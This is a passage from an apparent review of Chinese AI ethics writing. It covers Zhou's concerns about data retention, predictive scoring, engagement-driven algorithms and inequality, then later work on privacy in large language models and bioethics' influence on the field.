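His second problem concerns time. Computers keep old records, so a fight at school or a late loan payment may count against someone ten years later. Computers also make predictions, and Zhou asks whether people should be punished for something they have not done. He describes how the American government scored air passengers on how likely they were to be terrorists, and innocent people missed flights while officials questioned them. Zhou admits that the law already punishes some risks, such as drunk driving, because a driver with 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood is 2.5 times as likely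 to have an accident as a sober one. But if self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers, the same reasoning could justify arresting anyone who takes the wheel. The comparison with drunk driving is a little unfair, and the airport case is worse, because a driver can choose not to drink but a passenger can't choose his place of birth, which was one of the facts used in the terrorism score.

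Zhou's third problem is that algorithms steer people towards goals that are not their own. A news service that maximises clicks will learn to favour misleading headlines. Its designers can partly correct this by also measuring how long people read. Games and short videos are harder to correct, because users enjoy them and companies profit, while the damage to sleep or schoolwork builds up slowly. Zhou compares this to pollution and thinks it calls for outside intervention. An algorithm could also harden class divisions over decades if it offers the best opportunities to children from successful families because such children have tended to do well.

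This last concern is related to the older problem of the digital divide, in which some people lack technology or the skill to use it. In Zhou's example, however, everyone is online, and the inequality comes from how the algorithm treats them. Giving poor families better phones would not help, and might even supply the data the algorithm uses against their children.

More recent papers on AI have moved further from the 2014 article's list of problems. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Ethics and governance of general models*, consider privacy and fairness in AI models that can serve many purposes, along with unreliable answers, toxic language and the environmental impact of computing. Shi and Yang (2024), in *Difficulties and explorations in data privacy protection for large language models*, return to informed consent, which was central to Qiu's work. Writing from Shanghai's internet regulator,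 they discuss systems that developers train on enormous amounts of text. The problem of secondary use is severe here, because a developer can hardly ask permission from everyone whose words are in the training data, and could not tell them what the model would eventually do. Bioethicists had faced a smaller version of this problem with stored blood, but lawyers and computer scientists had also faced it with commercial data, so Shi and Yang need not have taken it from bioethics.

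Bioethics may have influenced Chinese AI ethics more through personal contact than through this article. Wang Guoyu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also works at Fudan University's centre for biomedical ethics, and Qiu and Zhai sat on a research ethics panel with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. Colleagues can pass on a way of reasoning about risk and consent without citing anything, so such influence is plausible but very hard to trace to a single article from 2014.
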